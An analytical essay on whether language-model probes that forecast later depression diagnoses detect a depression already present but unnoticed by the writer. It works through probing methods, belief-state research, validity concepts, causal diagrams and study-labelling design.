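# Forecasting a later outcome versus detecting a mental state a person has now but does not notice

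## Detectors, probes and mental states a person does not notice

Here, a detector is any procedure that turns a person's text, or a language model's internal activity while it processes that text, into a score about the person. Some detectors forecast fairly well who will later receive a psychiatric diagnosis, relapse or reach a crisis. People often take that success as evidence that the model has detected a condition the writer already had but had not noticed. An invented case helps show whether a forecast can support that conclusion.

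In March, a woman chats one evening with an AI assistant about a late project and waking at four every morning. The assistant asks whether she has been feeling low. She writes that she hasn't and is just tired. A detector attached to the assistant scores the conversation 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.70, so the system flags her. In August, a psychiatrist diagnoses her with depression.

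The March flag and the August diagnosis are consistent with several explanations. She may have been depressed in March without noticing. She may have known she was depressed and not wanted to tell a chatbot. Or she may have been well, and the score may have responded to something that makes later depression more likely, such as a risk factor like bad sleep, a downward trend, or an early sign that often leads nowhere. The August diagnosis would be the same in each case, so it does not show that the detector found something in March that she had not noticed herself.

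### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes, for every token, a long list of numbers, often several thousand. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a chosen label from them. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) follows the usual recipe to read the emotion in a user's utterance: pass the utterance through the model with the model's own parameters frozen, take the list of numbers at one layer (at the last token, say), and train a small network to predict the emotion label from that list. In its simplest form a probe is one line of arithmetic:

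score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels in the examples as closely as possible.

So the label determines what the probe learns. Suppose the operator in the opening case collected old conversations and labeled each one by whether its writer was diagnosed with depression in the following six months. Training would then find the mix of activations that best separates the two groups, and the formula does not restrict that mix to facts about the day of writing. If the operator had instead interviewed every writer on that day and used the results as labels, the weights might have been quite different. In both cases the score would be a number between 0 and 1, and nobody could tell from it which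 kind of label was used.

The usual measures of accuracy also depend on the label. Suppose the operator tries the probe on 1,000 new users, 50 of whom receive a diagnosis within six months. With the alarm threshold at 0.70, the probe flags 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 80%. It leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, so its specificity is 90%. A lower threshold would catch more of the 50 but also flag more of the 950. The AUC (area under the curve that plots this trade-off) covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case, here someone diagnosed within the six months, scores above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three figures would be the same even if none of the 50 had been depressed on the day they wrote.

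According to Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), researchers customarily say that a model represents a variable if its activations predict that variable. Garg re-examined several well-known probing results to see how well the wording alone would have predicted the same variables. In one of them, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short sequences from the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The role-played conversations gave these attributes away by design, so Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. The same concern applies to the woman's probe, because "Awake at four again" hints at her mood whether or not the model has formed any estimate of it.

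### Having a state and noticing it

An unaware state is a mental state that a person is in when the text is written and does not notice. Her reply in March, that she was just tired, could come out of four situations:

| Situation | Depressed in March? | What she notices | Is the denial honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state | No | Tiredness | Yes |
| Unnoticed | Yes | Little or nothing of the change in her | Yes |
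| Misnamed | Yes | Heaviness and loss of interest, which she puts down to overwork | Yes |
| Concealed | Yes | That she is depressed | No |

Research on detecting depression can easily end up testing cases other than the one where a person is depressed and does not notice. The eRisk lab, part of the CLEF evaluation conference, has asked research teams to judge from a conversation whether a simulated user is depressed. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) prints the instructions one team gave its model, which describe a user deliberately built to avoid direct questions about depression. Doing well on such a user shows that a system can get past evasion, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the system can detect depression in someone who would answer every question candidly and be wrong about their own state.

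Unnoticed states also differ in how easily a question makes the person notice them. *The experience and meta awareness of pleasure* gives the example of a reader whose mind has wandered, who experiences the daydream but for a while fails to notice having one. Asking "are you following this?" makes the reader notice at once. Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, quotes a case from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in which the person looks for the state and still does not notice it. Schwitzgebel is washing the dishes when his wife remarks that he seems angry about it. He sincerely tries to find the anger and does not find it, but he thinks she is right because she reads his face better than he introspects. The assistant did ask the woman in March, so if she was in an unaware state, it was one that a question did not make her notice.

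### Whether there are such states

The best-known experimental case is in *Unconscious Emotion*, by the psychologists Winkielman and Berridge. They showed participants happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for awareness, each hidden by a plainly visible neutral face that the participants had to classify as male or female. The participants then poured and drank an unfamiliar lemon-lime drink, and rated their feelings either before or after drinking. The hidden faces made no difference to the ratings, but thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second study, thirsty participants were willing to pay about twice as much for the drink after happy faces as after angry ones. An earlier experiment had left open the possibility that people had felt something and forgotten it. That is less likely here, because some participants rated their feelings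 straight after seeing the faces. Winkielman and Berridge point out that the studies concern only basic liking and disliking, which is very different from a mood that lasts for weeks.

Other evidence concerns states that last longer or matter more to the person. Jäger's *Affective Ignorance* (2009) draws on a study in which people worked for three hours in a simulated office. Those exposed to low-level noise showed more physiological and behavioural signs of stress than those in a quiet office, but the two groups gave the same answers when asked about feelings such as being bothered, worried or tense. Jäger also describes experiments on "repressors", people who report little anxiety but score high on a test of defensiveness. When shown footage of industrial accidents, for instance, they reported little or no distress, but reacted at least as strongly as the comparison groups in heart rate,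 skin conductance and behaviour. The philosopher Haybron's *Do we know how happy we are?* argues that a mood can greatly affect the quality of a person's experience even when they cannot discern it.

Research on alexithymia is often cited as evidence that people can have emotions they do not notice, but it is less direct evidence than it seems. The psychotherapist Peter Sifneos coined the term in 1973 for patients who had marked difficulty identifying their feelings, finding words for them and telling them apart from bodily arousal, as *The Multifaceted Nature of Alexithymia* recounts. *The Sound of Feelings* puts its prevalence at up to 10 percent. In a survey of 380 people that Jäger cites, those with higher alexithymia scores were also worse at recognising emotions in stories and photographs, even in tasks that required no words. He takes this as direct evidence that they lack adequate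 beliefs about their own emotions, but the stories and photographs show other people's emotions. A standard questionnaire for the trait also includes the item "I often don't know why I am angry", which people can agree with only if they have noticed their anger. Much of what is called alexithymia may therefore be misnaming feelings that the person has noticed. The research does show that some people's honest reports of how they feel are less reliable than others'.

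The main doubt is whether a state nobody feels can be an emotion. William James and (in some passages) Freud thought it could not, and some people still defend that view. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, published in November 2025, holds that emotion requires conscious experience and that some opposing arguments mistake the behaviour that accompanies an emotion for the emotion itself. On that view, the drink experiments show that people's brains processed the hidden faces and that this changed how much they poured, but they don't show that any emotion occurred.

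In *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, Fanciullo raises a related doubt about an example from Haybron. A refrigerator whines for hours, and the person in the kitchen stops noticing it. When the noise ends, the relief is so sharp that the hours before it seem to have been unpleasant. Fanciullo argues that the person was only disposed to feel unpleasantness and was not feeling it. If so, a detector that flagged this person would at most have found that disposition.

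Jäger replies that anyone who refuses to call the repressors' state anxiety must say what else it is, since their bodies and behaviour reacted like those of people who said they were anxious. *Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy* suggests that the two sides may be using a narrower and a broader concept of emotion, of which only the narrower requires conscious experience. That seems right for part of the dispute, but it does not help anyone tell whether a particular person is suffering.

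Depression is easier to deal with than a single emotion because the diagnosis does not depend entirely on a feeling. The American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including either depressed mood or loss of interest and pleasure. Other people's observations can count as evidence of depressed mood. The woman in March could therefore have met the criteria while truthfully denying that she felt low. So a study of unaware depression does not need to settle whether emotions can be unfelt, provided it specifies which symptoms it means and what would count as noticing them.

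### The inference and the step that needs support

Spelled out, the reasoning from the August diagnosis back to an unaware state in March goes like this:

1. In March the probe gave the woman's conversation a high score, computed from the model's activations.
2. Among people outside the training data, high scores from this probe go with later diagnoses of depression.
3. **The probe can forecast those diagnoses only because it responds to depression that is already present when people write. (This is the step that needs support.)**
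4. The woman honestly denied feeling low, so she had not noticed her depression.
5. If a probe can read a state from a model's activations, the model represents that state.
6. Therefore, in March, the model represented a depression that she had and did not notice.

Anyone can check premises 1 and 2 against the records. Premise 4 assumes that she was honest and that she did not misname symptoms she had noticed. Premise 5 is the custom that Garg questions. Premises 4 and 5 each need separate evidence, but they would matter little if premise 3 were false, because there would then be no depression in March for her to overlook or for the model to represent. Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, however high the AUC is.

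Psychologists have had terms for this distinction since the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe studies that correlate test scores with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the test is supposed to indicate. Such a study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent validity if the two are measured at essentially the same time. Comparing March scores with August diagnoses tests predictive validity. To test concurrent validity, someone would have had to assess the woman and the other users in March. The field's language makes the two easy to confuse. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) introduces the eRisk work as "early detection and prediction of depression" and mentions labels that sort people into "at risk" and "not at risk", which could refer to an illness now or later.

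Cronbach and Meehl also explain why a forecaster may never face the problem. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Someone using the test only to predict sweating needs to report just the coefficient and the conditions. Asking for other interpretations would make no sense, because nobody has offered one. It becomes reasonable once someone presents the correlation as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic aspiration, and an investigator can check, because a threat to the students' money should then produce different results from a threat to their grades. An operator who wants only to offer help to people likely to need it by August is likewise just making a prediction. Someone who tells the woman that she was already depressed in March is also interpreting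 what the test measures, and has to look for people for whom the rival explanations imply different results, such as bad sleepers who were well when they wrote.

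## Why an accurate forecast does not settle what is true now

Premise 3 is about people's mental state on the day they wrote, which a forecasting study does not record. A worked example shows how much remains unknown without that record.

### One result, three populations

Suppose the operator runs a detector in March on 1,000 new users, all of whom honestly say that they do not feel low. The detector flags 200 of them. By the end of August, 100 of the 1,000 have received a diagnosis of depression:

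| | Diagnosis by August | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in March | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 60% (60 of 100) and the specificity is 84% (760 of 900). The forecast is useful because 30% of flagged users later receive a diagnosis, compared with 5% of unflagged users.

The 200 flagged users could fit any of three descriptions. They may all have been depressed in March without noticing, in which case 60 eventually see a psychiatrist and the other 140 recover on their own or never ask for help. Or none of them was depressed in March, but all had lost a parent in childhood. The loss affects what they write about and makes later depression more likely, and 60 of them fall ill over the summer. Or they may be an even mixture, with 100 depressed and 100 well but bereaved, and 30 later diagnoses in each half.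 In all three cases, 20 of the 800 unflagged users were depressed in March, and all 20 are among the 40 who later receive a diagnosis.

| | All flagged users depressed in March | None depressed | Half depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later diagnoses that the detector flagged | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Users depressed in March that it flagged | 200 of 220 | 0 of 20 | 100 of 120 |
| Flags that were right about March | 100% | 0% | 50% |

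The operator's records are identical in all three cases. Data from a million users would make the 30% estimate more precise but still wouldn't show who was already ill in March. Even a detector that forecast perfectly, flagging exactly the 100 people who later receive a diagnosis, would be right about March only for those who were already ill by then, which could be all of them or none.

Under the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, the operator's detector counts as prognostic (about a later outcome), not diagnostic (about a present condition).

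Evidence can make one thing more likely, and that thing can make a second more likely, even though the evidence makes the second less likely. Roche illustrates this with playing cards in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*. A heart is certain to be red, and a red card is more likely than average to be a diamond, but a heart is never a diamond. The same pattern occurs in the population in which no flagged user is depressed. A flag raises the chance of a diagnosis from 10% to 30%, and a diagnosis raises the chance that the person was depressed in March from 2% to 20%, but a flag lowers the chance of depression in March from 2% to zero.

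Evidence does pass along such a chain under a condition that Roche takes from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji. Applied here, it requires that once someone knows whether a user received a diagnosis, the flag gives no further information about March. The size of the effect is then

P(S | F) − P(S) = [P(S | D) − P(S)] × [P(D | F) − P(D)] / [1 − P(D)]

where S is depression in March, F a flag and D a later diagnosis. With the figures just given, the right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.04, so a flag would raise the chance of depression in March from 2% to 6%. Roche shows that a weaker condition still guarantees some increase: among people with a diagnosis, and separately among people without one, flagged users must be at least as likely to have been depressed in March as that group as a whole. Either way, checking the condition takes a record of who was depressed in March.

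### Three causal diagrams

The populations differ in what connects the wording in March to the diagnosis in August. An arrow below means "is a cause of".

```
Depression already present

  depression in March --+--> wording in March --> high score
                        |
                        +--> diagnosis in August

Common cause

  loss in childhood ----+--> wording in March --> high score
                        |
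                        +--> depression in June --> diagnosis in August

Chain in which depression starts later

  overwork --> bad sleep in March --+--> wording in March --> high score
                                    |
                                    +--> depression in June --> diagnosis in August
```

The score forecasts the diagnosis in every diagram, but the user is depressed in March only in the top one. The diagrams for childhood loss and bad sleep have much the same shape because a single cause in each leads to both the wording and the later depression. But helping the user sleep in March might prevent the depression in June, whereas nobody can undo the childhood loss.

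The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* explains how the philosopher Hans Reichenbach excluded spurious causes. He checked whether some earlier or simultaneous event "screens off" one thing from another, meaning that their correlation disappears once that event is held fixed. Here, if childhood loss is the only link between score and diagnosis, then among people who all had such a loss, a high score no longer goes with a higher chance of diagnosis. If depression in March is the only link, the same happens among people who were all depressed in March. So the diagrams lead to different predictions, but nobody can test them without measuring the variable where the arrows divide.

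### The argument from optimal prediction

The best argument for premise 3 starts from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token. What people write depends on their condition, so a model that predicts their words well should have to infer that condition. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) defends a modest version of this, that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text. There is also a considerably stronger mathematical version.

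It uses hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state (possibly the same one), with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and revise it after every symbol. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, and the rule for revising it is

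η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here η is the current belief state and x is the symbol just seen. T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone is either low or well and sends one message a day. They mention being tired in 60% of messages when low and 20% when well, and each day they have a 90% chance of staying in the same state. An observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance they are low. After one mention of tiredness, the rule gives a 30% chance that they will be low the next day, and after a second mention, 55%. The chance that the next message mentions tiredness rises from 24% at the start to 32% after the first mention and 42% after the second. An observer who did not track the hidden mood would predict the messages less well.

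Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does anything like this. They proceeded as follows:

1. They generated sequences of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states.
2. They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. It received only the letters and never the hidden states.
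3. For every input sequence, they calculated the exact belief state with the rule above. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For this process, the points form an intricate fractal.
4. They recorded the transformer's activations on the same sequences, 64 numbers at the final layer, and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the points in the triangle.

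The fractal emerged gradually in the mapped activations over training. It was still there when the map was fitted on 20% of the data and checked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief state went with which sequence made the fitted points collapse to the middle of the triangle, so the map alone did not produce the fractal.

In some processes, two belief states imply the same next symbol but different later symbols. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one such process and compared distances between its activations with distances between belief states. The two matched closely, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit). When they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead of belief states, the R² was only 0.31. The transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next symbol, presumably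 because they could affect later symbols.

If this holds for people, a model that predicts text well tracks a distribution over the writer's hidden states. Unnoticed depression that affects the writing would be one of those states, and a probe that forecasts diagnoses might well be detecting it.

### What later work added

The first experiments used at most five hidden states and three symbols, which left doubt about whether the result applied to real models. Later work has removed much of that doubt. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers, and explains how a transformer can approximate step-by-step updating although it processes all tokens in parallel. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted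 six off-the-shelf language models with long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. They could read the belief states from the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they overwrote that part of the activations with a different belief state, the models' predictions changed to match it, which did not happen when they used a random one.

A hidden state can also have several parts, such as a person's mood, age and occupation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes networks that keep independent hidden factors in perpendicular parts of their activations. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other, which is closer to a conversation. Their transformers kept a separate belief about each agent. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions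 about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though not every process they tried could be steered this well.

Natural text is harder, because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by adding a known one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations at every token in one of eight directions, chosen by a hidden Markov chain. A smaller model then learned to predict the resulting text. A probe on the smaller model's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. Jerpelea also trained a model on text written without any pushing. A probe on that model beat chance too, though it recovered the belief state poorly. The eight directions correspond to features of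 ordinary language, so the model had learned them anyway. Garg's doubt about probes therefore applies to this kind of test too.

The evidence from entirely natural text is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for structures of this kind and examined 13 candidates. Five passed at least one version of a test of whether the whole structure predicts upcoming tokens better than its best single component. All 13 seemed to concern things like grammatical role, formality or first versus third person, and none appeared to concern the writer's mood. Levinson also had no known hidden states to check them against.

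### What this leaves open

I think it is sensible to accept much of this work, including the possibility that a large model tracks a writer's hidden condition, but Premise 3 still does not follow.

Suppose a model tracks three conditions perfectly: well and resilient, well but vulnerable, and depressed. Suppose also that the chances of a diagnosis by August are 2%, 30% and 60% respectively. The best forecast is then a weighted sum of the model's beliefs:

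forecast = 0.02 × P(resilient) + 0.30 × P(vulnerable) + 0.60 × P(depressed)

A user who is certainly well but vulnerable gets a forecast of 0.30, and so does a user with a 48% chance of being depressed and a 52% chance of being well and resilient. The model's activations distinguish these two users, but training a probe on later diagnoses doesn't teach it to do so, because the training depends only on each user's total probability of a later diagnosis. Even if the model's belief state is perfect, the probe's score therefore doesn't show whether a user is likely to be depressed now or only at risk of becoming depressed.

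*Computational Mechanics*, a founding text of the theory behind these experiments, treats all histories with the same distribution of futures as one hidden state. Psychiatrists group people by symptoms, so the two groupings can differ. Suppose two users both write about a late project and waking at four. One is depressed and the other is exhausted, but each possible continuation of the conversation is as likely for one as for the other. A model that predicts text perfectly can treat them as being in the same state. Two people with the same depression may also belong to different predictive states, because one will soon write about it to a friend and the other will stop writing to anyone.

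Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, observed this kind of merging in the board game Othello. They took models that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. They also trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits with an R² above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. These tests measure what a model carries over to a new task, so the results are compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that activations can hold finer distinctions. They show that a model can predict almost perfectly and still do poorly when trained further to recover the states that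 produced the data.

The mathematics does not require a forecasting model to represent psychiatric states either. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to find the most compact one. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) describes a system's state without hidden states, using only predictions of what an observer would see. In *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?*, networks trained on certain specially designed processes represented compact predictive states that were not probabilities over ordinary hidden states.

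Finally, a language model learns to predict text, and a conversation in March usually does not include the diagnosis a psychiatrist makes in August. Training pushes the model to track depression only to the extent that depression changes what people write, and the same is true of bereavement, insomnia and overwork. If an unnoticed depression does not affect what someone writes, the model cannot track it, however well it predicts text.

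### When a forecast is evidence about the present

A flag can still be good evidence of present depression. How good depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a flag for someone who is depressed now divided by the chance of a flag for someone who is not:

odds of depression after the flag = odds before the flag × P(flag | depressed now) / P(flag | not depressed now)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In the half-and-half population, the detector flagged 100 of the 120 depressed users (83%) and 100 of the 880 others (11%), which gives a ratio of about 7.3. The ratio is zero in the population where no flagged user was depressed, and infinite in the one where all of them were, because there the detector flagged nobody who was well. The operator's records of flags and diagnoses are consistent with all three values.

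The ratio also depends on the comparison group. Suppose 10% of users who sleep badly are depressed without noticing. If the detector flags 60% of the depressed bad sleepers and 50% of the others, the ratio is 1.2, and a flagged user's chance of being depressed rises only from 10% to 12%. If it flags just 5% of the others, the ratio is 12 and the chance rises to 57%. To rule out bad sleep as the explanation, a study must therefore show that the detector rarely flags bad sleepers who are not depressed.

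A forecast is also better evidence of a person's present state when the outcome follows soon after the text. The diagnostic criteria for depression require two weeks of symptoms, so someone diagnosed three days after writing would normally have had symptoms for about eleven days when they wrote. The diagnosis therefore comes close to measuring their state on the day of writing, and a detector that forecasts it well is probably responding to something already present. That could still be a symptom such as insomnia, which many people have without being depressed.

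Someone diagnosed with depression in August may not have been depressed five months earlier, in March. *Definitions of recovery and outcomes of major depression* followed patients from 23 treatment centres for ten years. When they entered the study, their current episode had lasted a median of 3.0 months, with a range from two weeks to four years. If people diagnosed in August resemble those patients, at least half of them were not yet in that episode in March. Those who were depressed in March may have been in a different episode. *A major depression prognosis calculator based on episode duration* reports that many episodes in the general population last only a few weeks, so someone could be depressed in March, recover by May and fall ill again in July. Short episodes can also make a good detector of present depression appear to forecast poorly, since people who recover quickly may never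 receive a diagnosis.

The outcome should also be a continuation of the earlier state. A diagnosis of depression can come later in an episode that had already begun. A crisis is less informative about the earlier state, because someone who was well in March might have a crisis in August after losing a job in July.

We already know that the woman in the opening case was diagnosed with depression in August. Her March flag is therefore further evidence that she was depressed in March only if, among people diagnosed in August, the detector flags those who were already depressed in March more often than those who became depressed later.

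## Labelling the present state, the person's awareness and the later outcome

That comparison needs a record made in March of who was already depressed. A claim about unaware depression also needs a record of what each person had noticed at the time. A study therefore needs three separately dated labels for every conversation, covering the person's present state, their awareness of it and the later outcome.

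### The three labels

Suppose the woman wrote to the assistant on 10 March.

| Label | How and when to obtain it | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Diagnostic interview within a few days of 10 March | Whether a flag picked up depression or only a raised chance of it |
| Awareness | Questions about what she has noticed, just before that interview | Whether a depressed user had missed the depression, misnamed it, hidden it or talked about it openly |
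| Outcome | Follow-up of every user to the end of August, recording both onset and diagnosis | Whether the detector forecasts anything, and whether flagged users who were well in March later fell ill |

A label's meaning depends on the period it describes. An interview about depression covers the previous two weeks, so one on 13 March describes the time from 27 February, and one on 10 April describes the time from 27 March. The April interview could miss an episode that ended before 27 March, or detect one that began after she wrote.

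Researchers should ask about awareness before the diagnostic interview. The interviewer asks about sleep, appetite, interest and concentration one at a time, and someone who had noticed nothing may start to notice partway through. It is safer to begin with an open question about what, if anything, has been different in the past two weeks and what the person thinks caused it. Researchers can then compare the answer with the symptoms the interviewer finds, which helps to separate depression the person mistook for something else from depression they did not notice.

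A flat denial is harder to label. *Moving Beyond Self-Report* (Barnes, Bahraini and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons why patients may not report suicidal thoughts. Some want to avoid or leave hospital, some have limited insight into their own minds, and some have thoughts that come and go and are absent during the interview. It cites a finding that 73% of US Veterans Health Administration patients who died by suicide had not reported such thoughts when assessed within a week of their death. That figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so it doesn't show how many of the patients were unaware of having suicidal thoughts.

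What people report also depends on what they are asked. Brent, Grupp-Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of self-reported risk and protective factors*, asked adolescents in emergency departments whether they had thought about killing themselves in the past week. Of those who said no, 14.4% reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm on another questionnaire, which covered the past two weeks. Some of them may have had the thoughts more than a week earlier, or thought only of self-harm. But a study that used only the question about the past week would have counted all of them as having no suicidal thoughts to report.

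Researchers can make concealment less likely by having someone with no say over treatment ask the questions. Some people will still conceal how they feel, so researchers can record at most that they found no sign of concealment.

Leaving out the awareness label can hide a serious weakness in a detector. Suppose interviewers find 120 depressed users, of whom 90 knew they were depressed and 30 had not noticed. If the detector flagged all 90 who knew and 10 of the 30 who didn't, it flagged 100 of the 120, a sensitivity of 83%, but its sensitivity for unaware depression is only 33%. This could easily happen if the detector relies on phrases that people use once they know something is wrong.

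The outcome label needs care because a missing record can look like a good outcome. Barnes and colleagues followed veterans for six months after a hospital stay, using interviews and medical records. They counted a record as evidence of no suicide attempt only if it showed that the veteran had denied any attempt when assessed at least five months later, or had been in residential care with regular clinical contact. Otherwise they treated the record as missing and relied on the interview if there was one.

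### What the Facebook study could and could not date

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, had only an outcome label, and their study shows how much that leaves open. They recruited patients at a large city emergency department who agreed to share both their Facebook posts and their medical records. They then proceeded as follows:

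1. They looked for the first date on which either of two diagnostic codes for depression appeared in a patient's record. There were 114 patients with such a code and at least 500 words of earlier posts.
2. For each of them, they randomly chose five patients with no such code and kept only the posts that those five had written before the same date. After they dropped one patient with too little text, 683 remained.
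3. They trained a simple statistical model on how often each person used particular words, two-word phrases and topics, and tested it on people it had not been trained on.

The AUC was 0.69. Demographic characteristics alone gave 0.57.

To test how early the prediction worked, Eichstaedt and colleagues used the 307 patients, 56 of them with a depression code, who had written at least 20 words in each of seven six-month windows. Posts from the last six months before the code, excluding the final 24 hours, gave an AUC of 0.72. Posts from between nine and three months before it gave 0.62, which is the basis for saying that prediction was possible three months ahead. The study doesn't establish that recent posts work better than a person's whole history, because the 0.69 for whole histories came from a different group of patients and, with only 56 cases, the 0.72 has a margin of error of roughly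 0.08.

The main difficulty is that the date of the code may not be the date the depression began. Three patients' records might first show depression on 1 September. One patient has been depressed since the beginning of February and has only now told a doctor. Another fell ill in mid-August. The third was depressed years ago and has been well since, but mentions it to a nurse while being treated for a broken wrist. All three get the same outcome label with the same date. The window from nine to three months before that date runs from the start of December to the end of May. The first patient was depressed for four of those six months, and the other two for none of them. If enough patients are like the first, the detector could reach 0.62 "three months ahead" purely by detecting depression that was already there.

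Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that depression may often be documented late, and that a code may reflect a patient's own report of past depression without implying current symptoms. The records also came from a single health system, so a patient diagnosed earlier elsewhere could appear as a new case.

They found that prediction improved as the posts got closer to the date of the code, and say that this makes their estimates more plausible. The improvement does suggest that the model picked up something real, but it would occur either if more and more of the patients were already depressed or if patients who were still well were showing more and more signs of the coming depression.

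A code also requires a visit to a doctor. Of the topics the paper discusses, the one most strongly associated with a later code contained words such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. People who see doctors often for any reason may also give them more chances to enter a code.

The comparison group has a similar problem, because doctors often miss depression. Eichstaedt and colleagues excluded 36 possible comparison patients who had received antidepressants without a depression code, but that could not remove everyone whose depression had been missed. If a third of the patients with a code were not depressed when they wrote their posts, and 10% of the comparison patients were, a detector that correctly identified everyone's state at the time of writing would have an AUC of only 0.78 against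 the codes. So the Facebook model's AUC of 0.69 doesn't measure how well it detects present depression, which could be better than that figure suggests or much worse.

The paper compares the model with depression questionnaires, which had matched insurance records about as well in an earlier study of 1,551 older adults. That is encouraging for predicting what a medical record will contain. But people report their symptoms directly on the questionnaires, so the modest agreement between questionnaires and records is also a reason to doubt that records measure a person's current state well.

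Nobody asked the patients what they had noticed, and a person can know for years that they are depressed without seeing a doctor about it. If a code came from the patient's own account of past depression, that patient knew about it by then. Many of the words that predicted a code, such as "tears", "cry" and "lost", are ones that people would tend to use about feelings they have noticed. Eichstaedt and colleagues were concerned with underdiagnosis and do not claim to have found depression that patients were unaware of. In their summary, they write accurately that posts can predict a future occurrence of depression in the medical record. Stony Brook University's *Social Media Posts Can Predict Depression* includes a looser remark, that depression appears "quite detectable" in this way. A reader could easily go further and conclude that Facebook posts reveal depression before the people who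 write them know about it.

### Measuring a state without relying on the person's report

People who are depressed without noticing it sincerely deny being depressed, so the label for their present state has to come from measures that rely less on how they see their own condition. Each of these measures tends to produce its own kind of error.

| Measure | What it adds | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
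| Clinical interview | Covers each symptom separately, and the interviewer can observe the person | Still depends largely on answers, so it misses what a person hides or has not noticed |
| Informant, such as a partner | Describes behaviour over weeks at home or at work | The informant may repeat what the person said, or misread them |
| Behavioural task | Gives a result that is hard to adjust on purpose | Results vary between sittings and respond to things other than the state |
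| Physiology | Records reactions that need no report | Shows arousal without showing which emotion, if any, caused it |
| Repeated momentary questions | Catch states that come and go, without relying on memory | Someone who doesn't notice a state can give the same wrong answer every time |
| Later recognition | Gives the person's own considered judgement | Knowing the outcome changes how people remember |

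A clinical interview can find unaware depression because someone who truthfully denies feeling low can still tell the interviewer that she wakes at four, has lost her appetite and no longer enjoys seeing friends. Jia-Richards, Ksheeraja and colleagues (2026), in *Slower motor speed as a predictor of suicide attempts in high-risk youth*, reduced the influence of any one interviewer by confirming diagnoses in meetings with a psychiatrist, and also drew on diagnoses in health records. Someone testing a detector can use health records too, but only those made before the text was written. Otherwise part of the later outcome ends up in the state label, and the detector is credited with detecting something it only forecast. The interviewer should also not know the detector's score, so that it cannot influence the diagnosis.

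Informants can notice what the person can't, as Schwitzgebel's wife did. But if the woman told her partner that she is depressed and he repeats this to researchers, his answer adds nothing to her own and shows that she knew. Researchers should therefore ask informants what they saw her do, for instance whether she stopped going out, before asking what they think is wrong.

Behavioural tasks avoid this difficulty but are noisy. *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth* reports an average correlation of 0.50 between two sittings of the same implicit association test, a reaction-time task. At that correlation, someone who scores in the upper half at one sitting has only about a two-in-three chance of doing so at the next. Some of that change may be genuine, but researchers can't tell how much from a single sitting.

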